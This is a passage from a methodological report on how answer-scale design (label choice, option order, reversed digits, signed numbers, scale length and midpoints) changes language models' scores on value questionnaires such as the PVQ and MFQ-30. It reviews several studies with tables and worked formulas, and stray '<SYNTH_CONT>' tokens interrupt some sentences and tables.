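position = (−0.91 + 0.48)/2 ≈ −0.21

The model therefore strongly favoured the word "no" and had a smaller recency bias. These figures are less certain than most because only 43% of Sonnet 4.5's matched question sets had usable answers to every question.

Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with other pairs of labels and varied which label stood for which verdict. For example, A meant yes in half the prompts and no in the other half. The table shows the reported effects converted into the share of answers that used the first label in each pair. A model with no preference between the labels would use the first one in 50% of its answers.

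| Model and reasoning setting | A (or B) | 1 (or 2) | + (or −) | "I do" (or "I do not") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | 30% | 38% | 39% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, off | 45% | 47% | 41% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5, off | 34% | 51% | 35% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5, none | 53% | 51% | 43% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, none | 46% | 44% | 47% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | 44% | 41% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 49% | 50% | 49% | 48% |
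| GPT-5.4 mini, high | 49% | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 48% | 48% | 50% | 55% |

Without reasoning, five of the six models were furthest from 50% on "I do" and "I do not". Meaningful labels therefore tended to influence the models' choices more than arbitrary ones, though Opus 5 was an exception. With high reasoning effort, the three GPT models' preferences mostly disappeared, apart from Luna's mild preference for "I do".

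Plus and minus signs were not neutral for some models either, which is a reason to be careful with signed digits. However, scales with negative numbers hardly changed the models' average ratings in the same study.

The design also reveals a preference for one verdict regardless of its label. Without reasoning, Luna looked almost unbiased on the ordinary yes-or-no questions, but it gave the affirmative answer 71% of the time when the labels were A and B. The preference also appeared with the other labels, so neither the letter A nor the word "yes" can explain it.

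The affirmative share depended heavily on the wording of the question, however. When Huang rewrote the whole question around the opposite action, instead of just changing "approve" to "oppose", the share fell to between 53% and 57%, which was no longer clearly different from half. The 71% should therefore not be treated as a general tendency to say yes, which would make a model rate all the PVQ's values higher.

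### Why undecided answers move most

The effects of word and position were largest on dilemmas where the model was undecided. Huang described this with a formula for the probability of choosing an action:

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ ± m)/s])

Here θ is the model's stance on the action, from −1 to +1. Huang estimated it from separate ratings. The pull of the word or position is m, with a plus sign when it favours the action and a minus sign when it works against it. The term s describes how gradually the answers change from one side to the other as θ changes.

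Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.3. If the model is undecided, with θ = 0, the probability of choosing the action is 66% when the pull favours it and 34% when it doesn't. If the model clearly supports the action, with θ = 0.8, the two probabilities are 97% and 88%. The same pull makes a difference of 32 percentage points in the first case and 9 in the second.

If ratings on a value questionnaire behave similarly, a new set of labels would move weakly held values more than strongly held ones. Centring wouldn't remove this shift because its size would vary by item. A test on items with obvious answers could also make a model seem unaffected by labels when it isn't.

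Numerical ratings may be more robust than yes-or-no answers. Huang had the models rate the actions and their alternatives on scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, varying the wording and direction. Stance, measured from −1 to +1, typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent versions, while the effects in the yes-or-no format reached 0.91. This is encouraging for Likert scales, but Huang's scales were long, used digits, and had verbal anchors only at the ends. The comparison is therefore little evidence about letters, phrases or a six-point scale with every point worded.

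### When a model's digits and words disagree

A researcher can ask for a number and a verbal answer together to check whether they match. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated topic, and then rated Putin's leadership and its effects on four seven-point scales.

The numbers and words usually agreed, but GPT-4o, for example, sometimes described Putin as a "Slightly to Somewhat Bad" leader (2.5 on the scale) and rated him 3.5. An error of one point would matter most on short questionnaires such as the PVQ-21.

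The researchers combined the verbal and numerical answers in their main analysis to test whether the essays changed GPT-4o's ratings more when the prompt presented the topic as a free choice. For the essays against Putin, a simple comparison gave a p-value of 0.015 with the verbal answers and 0.069 with the numbers, so only the verbal result was below the usual 0.05 threshold. The main statistical model found an effect of choice with both formats, and the two p-values don't show that the formats gave significantly different results. But a researcher who had collected only numbers might have reported the simple comparison differently.

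Lehr and colleagues studied attitudes to one politician, and their results don't show which answer is the better measure. On a value questionnaire, a mismatch would at least identify items that need checking, but a researcher who collected only digits would never see it.

### Asking for the exact phrase

Some researchers avoid the matching step by leaving out digits and letters and asking the model to repeat one of the phrases. Lim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*, used this format with the PVQ-40 and two other questionnaires. They tested whether language models playing fictional people could identify good new questionnaire items, so the ratings do not describe the models' own values.

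They also changed the PVQ's wording because this gave better results. The items used "they" instead of "he" or "she", and the answers used "them" instead of "me", as in "not like them". The researchers presented each item twice, once with the answers in each order, and averaged the two ratings.

Lim and colleagues leave out the labels and cite two earlier studies as evidence that doing so makes models less sensitive to the prompt. One is a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues. The other appears to be Huang and colleagues' study of 2,500 layouts, which can't support the claim because it compared five kinds of label with each other but never with an unlabelled list.

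Their results show that the format is usable. For Schwartz's values, the item sets their method selected ranked in the top 13% of all possible selections when judged against human answers. But they don't report a comparison with a labelled version of the same prompt, so the ranking doesn't show that phrases worked better than digits.

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Survey Response Generation*. They had ten open-weight models predict people's answers to political surveys in the United States and Germany. The prompts listed the answers either in full or with letters, in the original or reverse order. Neither format was clearly better at matching the human answers.

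How the researchers obtained the answer made a bigger difference. They measured agreement across the four layouts with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

| Method of obtaining the answer | Models with 7–8 billion parameters | Models with 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| The same, with only valid answers allowed | 0.15 | 0.53 |
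| Choosing a complete answer from a restricted list | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Writing freely, then classifying the text | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Ahnert and colleagues attribute the low agreement of the first-token methods to biases involving particular answers, such as the letter A. However, the table combines changes of label with changes of order, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Three of the four surveys asked only about voting, and the fourth had seven questions with five-point scales. The models were imitating people, which could make their answers more or less stable than if they were answering for themselves.

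These results give only weak support for removing labels from the PVQ. With phrases, the model doesn't have to match a digit to its meaning, but Johnson's phrases had unequal priors, and in Huang's experiment, meaningful words often biased answers more than digits did. Existing value profiles can't show whether removing labels helps, because the studies differ in more than their labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, an experiment would have to give the same models the same value items in both formats and keep the number, wording and order of the answers constant.

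## The direction of the scale

A researcher who reports that a model's scores changed on a "reversed scale" may have listed the answers in the opposite order, changed which digit goes with which verbal anchor, or done both. Each method tests for a different tendency in the model's answers.

### Three ways to reverse a scale

One item on the MFQ-30 asks how much the respondent agrees that "Justice is the most important requirement for a society." The table shows the official answers, numbered from 1 to 6, and the three ways to reverse them.

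| Layout | Answers in the order the prompt lists them | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 = strongly disagree, 2 = moderately disagree, 3 = slightly disagree, 4 = slightly agree, 5 = moderately agree, 6 = strongly agree | none |
| List reversed | 6 = strongly agree, 5 = moderately agree, and so on down to 1 = strongly disagree | none |
| Digits swapped | 6 = strongly disagree, 5 = moderately disagree, and so on down to 1 = strongly agree | 7 − d |
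| Both | 1 = strongly agree, 2 = moderately agree, and so on up to 6 = strongly disagree | 7 − d |

In the last two layouts, a high digit means disagreement, so the researcher subtracts each digit d from 7 before scoring.

Suppose three models all answer 5 in the original layout, but for different reasons. One chooses the words "moderately agree", one always chooses the digit 5, and one always chooses the fifth answer in the list. Their scores after recoding would be as follows.

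| Layout | Model that follows the meaning | Model that follows the digit | Model that follows the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| List reversed | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Digits swapped | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Reversing only the order of the options shows whether a model tends to pick a certain position in the list, and swapping only the digits shows whether its answers depend on the digits. Making both changes at once can show that there is a problem, but not which of the two is responsible.

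A model's answers can also depend on the digits without being biased toward any one of them. The model may judge the item properly but use high digits for agreement even when the prompt reverses the scale. On the justice item, it would answer 5 in every layout, like a model that always picks 5. The difference would show on a statement the first model rejects, which it would rate 1 or 2.

Researchers' names for these layouts can be confusing. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) used all three reversals on a seven-point questionnaire about utilitarian moral views. It calls the layout that reverses only the list "inverted agreement and numbers", although every digit keeps its meaning. "Inverted agreement" is its name for the layout that changes both the order of the answers and their digits. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) makes both changes to a depression questionnaire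 and calls this a "reverse-option" version. The answer "I do not feel sad" moves from the top of the list to the bottom and its digit changes from 0 to 3, so the researchers subtract the result from 3.

Rupprecht and colleagues describe the reversed scale in their World Values Survey experiment in two incompatible ways. In their text's example, 1 changes from "very important" to "not important", so both the order of the answers and their digits change. In their table of prompts, the list is reversed but each answer keeps its digit, so "very important" comes last but is still 1. This discrepancy affects their finding of recency bias. If the table is right, models chose "very important" more often because of its new position. If the text is right, "very important" also had a higher digit, and a preference for high digits could explain part of the increase.

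### The Norwegian MFQ-30 study

Andersen and Dichas provide the most detailed evidence on scale direction from a moral questionnaire. They gave the Norwegian MFQ-30 to six open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma 4-E4B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and two NorMistral models. They presented each item in a separate conversation. They compared the models with 1,282 Norwegians who had answered the questionnaire in a web panel in September 2021. Highly educated people were slightly overrepresented in this group.

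The researchers ran every model with 1 at the low end of the scale and again with 1 at the high end, then recoded each rating d from the second run as 7 − d. The same formula applies to the averages from first-token scoring, so 2.42 on the reversed scale becomes 4.58.

Their paper is also unclear about what they reversed. One passage refers to the order of the labels, while another describes flipping only the digits. They recoded the answers by subtracting them from 7, which would have turned agreement into disagreement if each label had kept its digit. The digits must therefore have changed meaning, and two models' answers passed a check after recoding, which confirms this. The order of the words may also have changed, so the experiment can't fully separate a preference for digits from a preference for positions.

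### The attention check

To pass the attention check that Andersen and Dichas used, a model had to answer 3 or lower on the item about maths and 4 or higher on the item about doing good.

The 92.2% threshold is demanding because it comes from the Norwegian sample, which already excluded 35 inattentive people. The researchers considered requiring the most extreme answers, 1 and 6, but only 33% of the Norwegians would have passed. Any threshold between 37.2% and 93.8% would have given the same result, because no model in any single-item condition had a pass probability in that range.

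Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B passed in both directions. Qwen3-8B passed with a probability of 99% on the normal scale but only about 30% on the reversed one. The other three models failed even on the normal scale.

Andersen and Dichas interpret Qwen3-8B's result as a sign that the model responds to the digits' position on the scale instead of the meaning of their labels. It can't simply be giving the same digit every time, because no single digit passes both items on the normal scale. But if it had consistently used high digits to mean more, it would have failed the reversed check almost every time, for example by giving maths a 1, which becomes a 6 after recoding.

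A model that picked digits at random would pass each item half the time and both items 25% of the time. Qwen3-8B's 30% is close to that, so its answers on the reversed scale may have been nearly random rather than consistently in the wrong direction. It could also have passed one item often and the other rarely. The joint probability doesn't distinguish these cases.

The check can detect a failure that the foundation scores don't show. But it has only one item in each half of the questionnaire, and both have obvious answers. A model could pass it and still tend to choose high digits on the scored items.

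Direction also mattered when the researchers put many items in one prompt and let the models write freely. Gemma 4 gave 27 usable answers on the normal scale and 19 on the reversed one. The researchers left these runs out of their analysis.

### Measuring the distance from the human average

Andersen and Dichas compared each model's five foundation scores with the Norwegian averages using the squared Mahalanobis distance (d²). For a single score, d² is the gap between the model and the human average, divided by the standard deviation among people, then squared. With several scores, it also accounts for which scores tend to rise and fall together in people.

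For two scores, the formula is

d² = (u² + v² − 2ρuv) / (1 − ρ²)

where u and v are the two gaps in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between the scores among people. Care and fairness correlate at .61 in the Norwegian sample. A model that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a d² of 2.8. A model that is 1.5 above on care and 1.5 below on fairness has a d² of 11.5, because few people combine a high score on one with a low score on the other.

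A d² of zero means that a model's scores equal the Norwegian averages. On any questionnaire with five scores, the average d² of the people in the sample is 5, so a model with a d² near 5 is about as far from the averages as a typical respondent.

The table gives the results for the three models that passed the attention check on the normal scale. The last row uses a persona prompt, a short description of the person the model should answer as.

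| Measure | Gemma 4 | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| d², normal scale | 5.42 | 8.98 | 11.59 |
| d², reversed scale | 2.80 | 4.42 | excluded |
| Average of the two d² values | 4.11 | 6.70 | – |
| d² of the averaged profile | 3.65 | 6.26 | – |
| d² of the averaged profile, with a persona | 2.05 | 2.37 | 1.81 |

Reversing the scale roughly halved the distance from the average for both models that passed in both directions. Qwen3-14B was much further from the average than a typical Norwegian on the normal scale, but slightly closer on the reversed one. A researcher who had used only one direction could have reported either result, depending on which direction they chose.

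The smaller distances do not show that the reversed scale is more accurate. A model's values might be far from the Norwegian average, and a response bias could move its scores closer by accident. Andersen and Dichas say they can't tell which direction better reflects a model's profile. They report the average of the two profiles as the main result, which assumes that the bias is equally strong in both directions.

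### Why the averaged profile has a smaller distance

The researchers averaged the foundation scores first and then calculated the distance. For Gemma 4, this gives a d² of 3.65, whereas averaging its two d² values gives 4.11. The results differ because the distance involves squaring.

Suppose one of a model's scores is 2 standard deviations above the human average with the normal scale and 1 above with the reversed scale. The squared distances are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. Averaging the two scores first gives 1.5 above, for a squared distance of 2.25. If the scores were instead 1 above and 1 below, each would have a squared distance of 1, but their average would match the human average.

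The general rule, for any number of scores, is

d² of the averaged profile = average of the two d² values − ¼ × d² between the two profiles

The averaged profile's d² can't be larger than the average of the two runs' d² values, and the more the runs disagree, the further it falls below that average. Averaging can therefore make a model look more human just because its answers depend on the direction of the scale.

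The rule also shows how far reversing the scale moved each profile, which the two distances from the Norwegian average don't show directly. For Gemma 4, the difference of 0.46 between 4.11 and 3.65 implies a d² of about 1.8 between its normal and reversed profiles, and the figure for Qwen3-14B is also about 1.8. The average d² between two randomly chosen Norwegians is 10. After taking square roots to get ordinary distances, we find that reversal moved these models' profiles by a little over 40% of the typical distance between two people.

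### How Gemma 4's scores changed

In the Andersen and Dichas data, Gemma 4 scored 34.7 for both care and fairness on the normal scale, where scores range from 6 to 36. Its averages across the normal and reversed scales were 33.0 and 33.3, so its reversed scores must have been about 31.3 and 31.9. Reversing the scale lowered the care score by about 3.4 points and the fairness score by about 2.8, or roughly half a point per item. Both scores were still well above the Norwegian averages of 26.7 and 27.0.

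On the normal scale, the model's average for care and fairness was 11 points above its average for loyalty, authority and purity. The gap was still about 11 points in the averaged profile, so reversing the scale seems to have lowered the scores of both groups by a similar amount. However, the reported gap is rounded, and individual foundations may have moved differently.

A constant lean toward high digits would have this effect. A model with an underlying score of θ on an item and an upward lean of b gives θ + b on the normal scale. On the reversed scale, it gives 7 − θ + b, which becomes θ − b after recoding. The two scores differ by 2b, so a drop of half a point per item corresponds to a lean of about a quarter of a point. Centring would remove most of this shift, but Andersen and Dichas used uncentred scores.

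The same algebra shows that using only the reversed scale changes +b to −b in every score without removing the bias. Meyer and colleagues likewise concluded from their personality and risk tests that reversing the scale for all items is not enough to separate bias from content.

The averaged profiles differ in ways that a constant lean can't explain, since a constant lean would not change the order of the foundations. Gemma 4 rated care and fairness above the other three foundations, as Norwegians do. Qwen3-14B also rated purity highly, at 26.7 compared with the human average of 20.0. But the researchers don't report the order separately for each direction of the scale, so it is unclear how stable it was.

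### The effect of a persona prompt

Andersen and Dichas also told the models, in a few sentences at the start of the prompt, to answer as an adult Norwegian who had been randomly selected for a survey. With this persona, Qwen3-8B's probability of passing the attention check on the reversed scale rose from about 30% to about 98%, even though the items and the scale stayed the same.

The researchers suggest that the persona changed how Qwen3-8B processes reversed items. A simpler explanation is the persona's last sentence, which says that the respondent answers honestly and attentively. That might be enough to make a model use the definitions of the digits. Testing that sentence and the persona's nationality separately would show which one mattered.

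The persona, an instruction to answer like a Norwegian, also brought the models closer to the Norwegian averages, reducing the d² of the averaged profile by 44% for Gemma 4 and 62% for Qwen3-14B. Reversing the scale without a persona had a similar effect, reducing d² by 48% and 51%, respectively.

The persona contained no questionnaire scores, but it described the respondent as having a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians. This description could make Gemma 4's answers less extreme, which would lower its very high care and fairness scores even if the model had no information about Norwegian morality.

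The three models that had failed on the normal scale also failed with the persona. Averaged over both directions, their probabilities of passing were 17.1%, 19.3% and 33.1%, again close to the 25% expected from random digits.

These results come from small models and a single language. Larger models may follow a reversed scale more reliably, and an English version might be easier for the same models. The researchers ran each condition once with one prompt template. Repeating a run wouldn't change the result, because first-token scoring reads fixed probabilities, but different wording might. They had already found that the words just before the answer changed the size of the scores, so the exact distances are less certain than the finding that direction matters.

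### Earlier evidence from personality tests

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) showed in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* that the direction of the scale can change a model's scores. They gave a 300-item personality inventory to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models at a temperature near zero. They took three prompts from earlier research, put them all on a five-point scale and ran each in both directions.

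One prompt labelled the answers with letters, from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". Another used digits, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". A third had no list of answers, only a statement that 1 meant agree and 5 meant disagree. The table gives the average of the five trait scores for each prompt.

| Model | Letters: original | Letters: reversed | Digits, all points worded: original | Digits, all points worded: reversed | Digits, ends only: original | Digits, ends only: reversed |
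|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.28 | 4.01 | 3.22 | 3.62 | 2.55 | 3.50 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.03 | 4.18 | 2.84 | 3.25 | 3.94 | 3.43 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.84 | 3.96 | 2.56 | 3.46 | 4.32 | 3.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.65 | 2.96 | 2.90 | 3.05 | 2.63 | 4.35 |

Reversing the scale changed the scores most when the prompt defined only the ends of the scale. Reversal raised the scores of ChatGPT and the smallest Llama model but lowered those of the other two, so no single correction would work for all four models.

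The researchers tested whether each trait's distribution of item scores differed between the two directions, making 15 comparisons per model. They found significant differences in 8 comparisons for the largest Llama model, 11 for the middle one, 13 for the smallest and at least 14 for ChatGPT. However, they describe these comparisons in one passage as between the original scale and the reversed one, and in another as between the three reversed prompts.

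Gupta and colleagues do not explain how they recoded the ratings when the digits changed meaning. On the prompt without a list, ChatGPT's average was 2.55 in the original direction. Subtracting this from 6 gives 3.45, close to the 3.50 it scored in the other direction. That would happen if ChatGPT gave the same verdicts both times and nobody inverted the digits. The largest apparent effect on ChatGPT might therefore come from the scoring and not the model. This explanation doesn't work for the Llama models on that prompt, because their two averages do not add up to about 6.

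With the letters reversed in the lettered prompt, all 60 of Llama-2-13B's neuroticism items scored 4, as did 59 of ChatGPT's 60. A neuroticism scale also has reverse-keyed items, so an attentive respondent would not give them all the same answer. Most likely, both models gave nearly every statement the same answer and the scores aren't corrected for reverse-keyed items.

That would make the figures poor measures of personality, but they would still show how often the models endorsed statements under each layout. On the PVQ, where every item is forward-keyed, such a habit would directly affect the scores. With the original letters, ChatGPT's answers varied much more between items, so its average hardly changed even though its pattern of answers did.

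People react differently. Gupta and colleagues cite two studies in which reversing the answer scale left human personality scores unchanged.

*LMLPA* (2024) later tested a better model, GPT-4 Turbo, and also found some dependence on direction. It gave the model 44 personality questions with the rating scale in both directions, then recoded the reversed ratings by subtracting them from 6. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately. Because the paper states this recoding, the disagreement is less likely to come from a failure to invert the reversed ratings.

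### When the answer is in the text

Direction seems to matter less when a text largely determines the answer. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had a model write an argument from one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and then identify the position from the argument alone. GPT-4o-mini identified the position correctly 57.0% of the time, compared with 58.4% when the answers ran from negative to positive and an average of 56.9% across five shuffled orders.

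This fits the finding that the order and wording of answers affect a model most when it is undecided. But an overall success rate can stay the same while individual answers change. In the original order, GPT-4o-mini recovered "agree strongly" 93.3% of the time and "disagree strongly" 78.4%. If reversing the scale had swapped these two rates, the average would have stayed the same. Liu and colleagues therefore show that reversal didn't make the model much better or worse at this task, but it may still have changed which answers the model chose.

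### What this means for the PVQ

No published study appears to report a model's PVQ scores separately for the two directions. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* collected the necessary data by giving the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 to eight open-weight models with the answers listed both from high to low and from low to high, but it combined the two directions before reporting scores. Lim and colleagues also averaged their two directions.

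Marraffini and colleagues also averaged scores on their moral questionnaire over six layouts, four with digits and two with only words, and didn't report scores for each layout. In a separate check, they asked GPT-3.5 about one statement several times under different layouts and found that its answers differed significantly (p = 0.022). The test doesn't identify which layouts caused the difference. The p-value also probably overstates the evidence, because repeated answers at temperature zero are nearly copies.

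Some of their other results look as though the models failed to follow the reversed digits. On statements about helping everyone impartially, Falcon-40B's ratings had a standard deviation of 2.76, close to the maximum of 3 for a scale from 1 to 7. A model that always answered 7 would produce a spread of this size, because it would score 7 on half of the numbered layouts and 1 on the other half. A model that gave extreme answers at random could also produce it. The researchers excluded this result and four others because the answers varied too much.

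The nearest evidence from a value survey comes from *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, which reports that Phi-3-mini's normalised averages on the World Values Survey were about 0.20 higher in the original order. That would be about one point on the PVQ's scale from 1 to 6, though the World Values Survey's questions are not portraits like the PVQ's.

How much a reversal would damage a PVQ profile depends on the reason for the change. A constant lean toward high digits would lower every score by the same amount after recoding, and centring would remove it. A model that sometimes ignored the new meaning of the digits would do more harm. Suppose it treats high digits as "more like me" on a share c of its answers, although the prompt defines them the other way round. A value with a true score of s would then receive

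s′ = (1 − c)s + c(7 − s)

This multiplies every gap between two values by 1 − 2c. The table applies the formula to a model with scores of 5.0 for benevolence, 4.6 for self-direction, 3.8 for security and 2.6 for power.

| Share of answers misread | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
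| 100% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

At 30%, the model seems to have weak priorities. At 50%, it seems to have none, and at 100%, power becomes its most important value. Centring can't correct any of these profiles.

This risk is greatest with the European Social Survey's version of the PVQ-21, because its official scale gives the lowest digit to "very much like me". A researcher who copies that scale into a prompt is using a direction that would count as reversed in most other studies. The PVQ also has no attention items like those that exposed the problem in Qwen3-8B, so a researcher could mistake a profile flattened by misread digits for that of a model with no strong values.

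## Which scale choices change scores most

Scale direction, answer labels, scale length and neutral answers can each change scores. The evidence doesn't show which changes them most, because it comes from different models and questionnaires and is reported in different units.

A fair comparison of scale choices needs pairs of scales that differ in only one choice, and one measure that applies to every change. It should include several models, because reversing a scale has raised some models' scores and lowered others'. It also needs repeated runs of the unchanged scale, to show how much of a difference is noise.

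Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) met most of these conditions in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, where models rated texts instead of answering questions about themselves.

### An experiment with 16 scales

The researchers varied each scale's format, range and sign. The format allowed either whole numbers only or any number, including decimals. The range was 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Scales were either signed, with zero in the middle (such as −2 to +2), or unsigned (such as 1 to 5). These options give 16 scales, and 40 pairs of them differ in exactly one feature.

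Five models from 2026 used all 16 scales: GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash. They rated the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from US news articles, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. Each model rated every text on every scale twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a detailed scoring rubric, for a total of nearly 1.9 million ratings.

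Jo and colleagues measured how much scores changed between two scales in two ways. First, they normalised all ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and averaged the absolute difference between each text's scores on the two scales. Second, they divided that range into equal thirds (low, middle and high) and counted the texts that moved to a different third. For example, a comment rated 3 on the scale from 1 to 5 and +1 on the scale from −2 to +2 has normalised scores of 0.50 and 0.75. Its score changes by 0.25, and it moves from the middle third ("moderately toxic") to the high third ("extremely toxic").

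| Feature changed | Number of pairs | Mean change in normalised score | Texts changing category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format (decimals or whole numbers) | 8 | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range (number of points) | 24 | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign (signed or unsigned) | 8 | 0.085 | 20.3% |

A change of 0.10 would be half a point on the PVQ's 1-to-6 scale. The three features had almost the same effect. Reversing the sign changed scores the least but moved the most texts to a new category, which can happen when many scores lie near a boundary.

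Value questionnaires use only whole numbers, and on whole-number scales the features were less equal in their effects. Changing the range of these scales moved scores by 0.128 and put 21.5% of texts in a new category, compared with 0.068 and 14.9% when the models could use decimals. Changing the sign had the opposite pattern, moving 16.3% of texts to a new category on whole-number scales and 24.4% on decimal ones. So on scales like the PVQ's, range mattered more than sign. But the average for range includes comparisons as extreme as a 3-point scale with a 21-point one, and few researchers would be deciding between those two.

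Rounding may account for much of the effect of scale length. If a model's judgements were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and it always picked the nearest available number, scores on two whole-number scales from this set would differ by about 0.09 on average, compared with the 0.128 the researchers found. Rounding explains less on long scales. Switching from decimals to whole numbers moved scores by 0.146 on three-point scales, where rounding alone would move them by 0.125, and by 0.078 on 21-point scales, where rounding alone would move them by only about 0.01.

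Some of the remainder may be unrelated to the scale. The three open-weight models ran at a temperature of 1.0, so they could give the same text different ratings on the same scale. Jo and colleagues do not report how large these differences were, which makes it hard to tell how much of the 0.098 is noise.

The pairs were also not perfectly matched. Longer whole-number scales had verbal anchors at more levels than shorter ones. The unsigned scales began at 1 when they had 3 or 5 points and at 0 when they had 11 or 21. Changing the range could therefore also change the wording and the lowest digit.

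### The task mattered more than the kind of change

The experiment produced 1,200 estimates for each measure, one for every combination of 40 pairs, three tasks, five models and two prompts. The researchers calculated how much of the variation among these estimates each factor explained.

| Source of variation | Mean change in score | Texts changing category |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the 40 pairs of scales | 40.3% | 8.9% |
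| Task | 29.7% | 58.9% |
| Particular pairs having larger effects on particular tasks | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Model | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Prompt (plain or with a rubric) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| All other combinations | 11.6% | 14.9% |

These percentages describe how much the effect of a new scale varied, not how much the scores varied. The kind of feature (format, range or sign) accounts for only 1.2 of the 40.3 percentage points, so the 40.3% is not evidence that these features differ in importance. Most of the rest depends on the particular scales in the pair, such as how many points they have and whether they allow decimals.

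Toxicity ratings were the least stable. Depending on the feature, 29–40% of comments changed category, compared with 13–15% of news sentences and 8–10% of film reviews. Differences between models were much smaller, with Qwen the most sensitive and Gemini the least. Within each model, the effects of the three features were within five percentage points of each other.

More reasoning made scores only slightly less sensitive to the scale. When the researchers raised the three open-weight models from their lowest to their highest reasoning setting, the mean change in score fell by 0.009 for format, 0.006 for range and 0.016 for sign. For Qwen, however, the share of texts that changed category when the range changed rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

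### Why signed digits affected toxicity most

Political leaning and sentiment are two-sided constructs that run from one pole through neutral to the opposite pole, so a negative number suits a negative review. Toxicity is one-sided because it runs from none to a lot, with nothing below zero.

On a signed toxicity scale from −2 to +2, −2 means "not toxic" and 0 means "moderately toxic". The prompt told the models to give the lowest score to a text with no toxicity, but they seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic", perhaps because zero usually means none. A model that does this gives a harmless comment a 0, which becomes 0.50 instead of 0 after rescaling, and a mildly rude comment a +1, which becomes 0.75 and falls in the high category. Consistent with this explanation, the models put 47–52% of comments in the high category on signed scales that allowed decimals, compared with 12–22% on the unsigned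 versions.

People make a similar shift. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it was numbered from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10, even though the end labels were the same. The negative numbers led respondents to interpret the low end as the presence of an opposite quality.

This matters for value questionnaires because most of their official scales are one-sided. The relevance half of the MFQ-30 and the whole MFQ-2 run from none to a lot. The PVQ is nearly one-sided too, since "not like me at all" suggests a lack of resemblance more than an opposite value. Only the agreement half of the MFQ-30 is clearly two-sided. If the toxicity result carries over, numbering the MFQ-2's answers from −2 to +2 could inflate scores, because a model that meant "does not describe me at all" might answer 0 instead of −2.

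The evidence for this explanation comes from a single one-sided task, and one-sidedness doesn't fully explain the toxicity results. Comments also changed category more often than other texts when the researchers changed the format or the range. The extra effect of sign was smaller, with the gap between the effects of sign and format 8 percentage points wider for toxicity than for political leaning.

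Uncertainty might explain part of the rest. The models' toxicity scores correlated with human ones at only 0.24 to 0.38, compared with 0.87 to 0.95 for sentiment. The human toxicity scores recorded how many people found a comment toxic, not how toxic it was, so the low correlation doesn't prove that the models were unsure. If they were, the result would match Huang's finding that undecided answers change most.

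### What the text-rating experiment leaves out

The film-review results suggest that scores are more stable when the text clearly supports one answer. A value item such as "It is important to him to be rich" gives a model nothing to check its answer against, so ratings of such items might be less stable. But they might be more stable if the model has learned to strongly favor one answer. The experiment can't show which is true, because the models never rated themselves.

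It also doesn't test the effect of including a midpoint or reversing the scale. Every scale had an exact midpoint, unlike the PVQ and the MFQ-30, and every scale ran from low to high. To compare those two effects, we have to return to the World Values Survey.

### Midpoint or direction?

Rupprecht and colleagues tested both changes on the same questions. The table shows the share of questions on which a model's answers stayed exactly the same, averaged over their nine models. It omits a separate column for the six five-point questions because there are too few of them to be informative.

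| Change | All 62 questions | 18 three-point questions | 25 four-point questions | 13 ten-point questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order reversed | 37% | 35% | 39% | 40% |
| Middle answer added or removed | 40% | 28% | 57% | 23% |
| "Don't know" removed | 54% | 57% | 56% | 39% |

Overall, reversal and the midpoint are nearly tied. Reversal changed answers on more questions for six of the models, and the midpoint did so for Gemini, Phi and Mistral. The two smallest Llama models were erratic throughout, but the result is still close without them, at 47% for reversal and 49% for the midpoint.

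Although the two changes tied overall, reversal disturbed more answers than adding a neutral option on four-point questions and fewer on ten-point questions. The four-point result is more relevant to the PVQ and the MFQ-30, which also have short scales with an even number of points. However, the four-point and ten-point questions also cover different topics.

These shares record only whether anything changed, so one different answer in 25 runs counts as much as a complete switch. The midpoint figures may also include answers whose number changed but whose wording didn't. Inserting "neutral" as the third answer moves "not very important" from 3 to 4, and the researchers don't say whether they matched answers by wording or by number.

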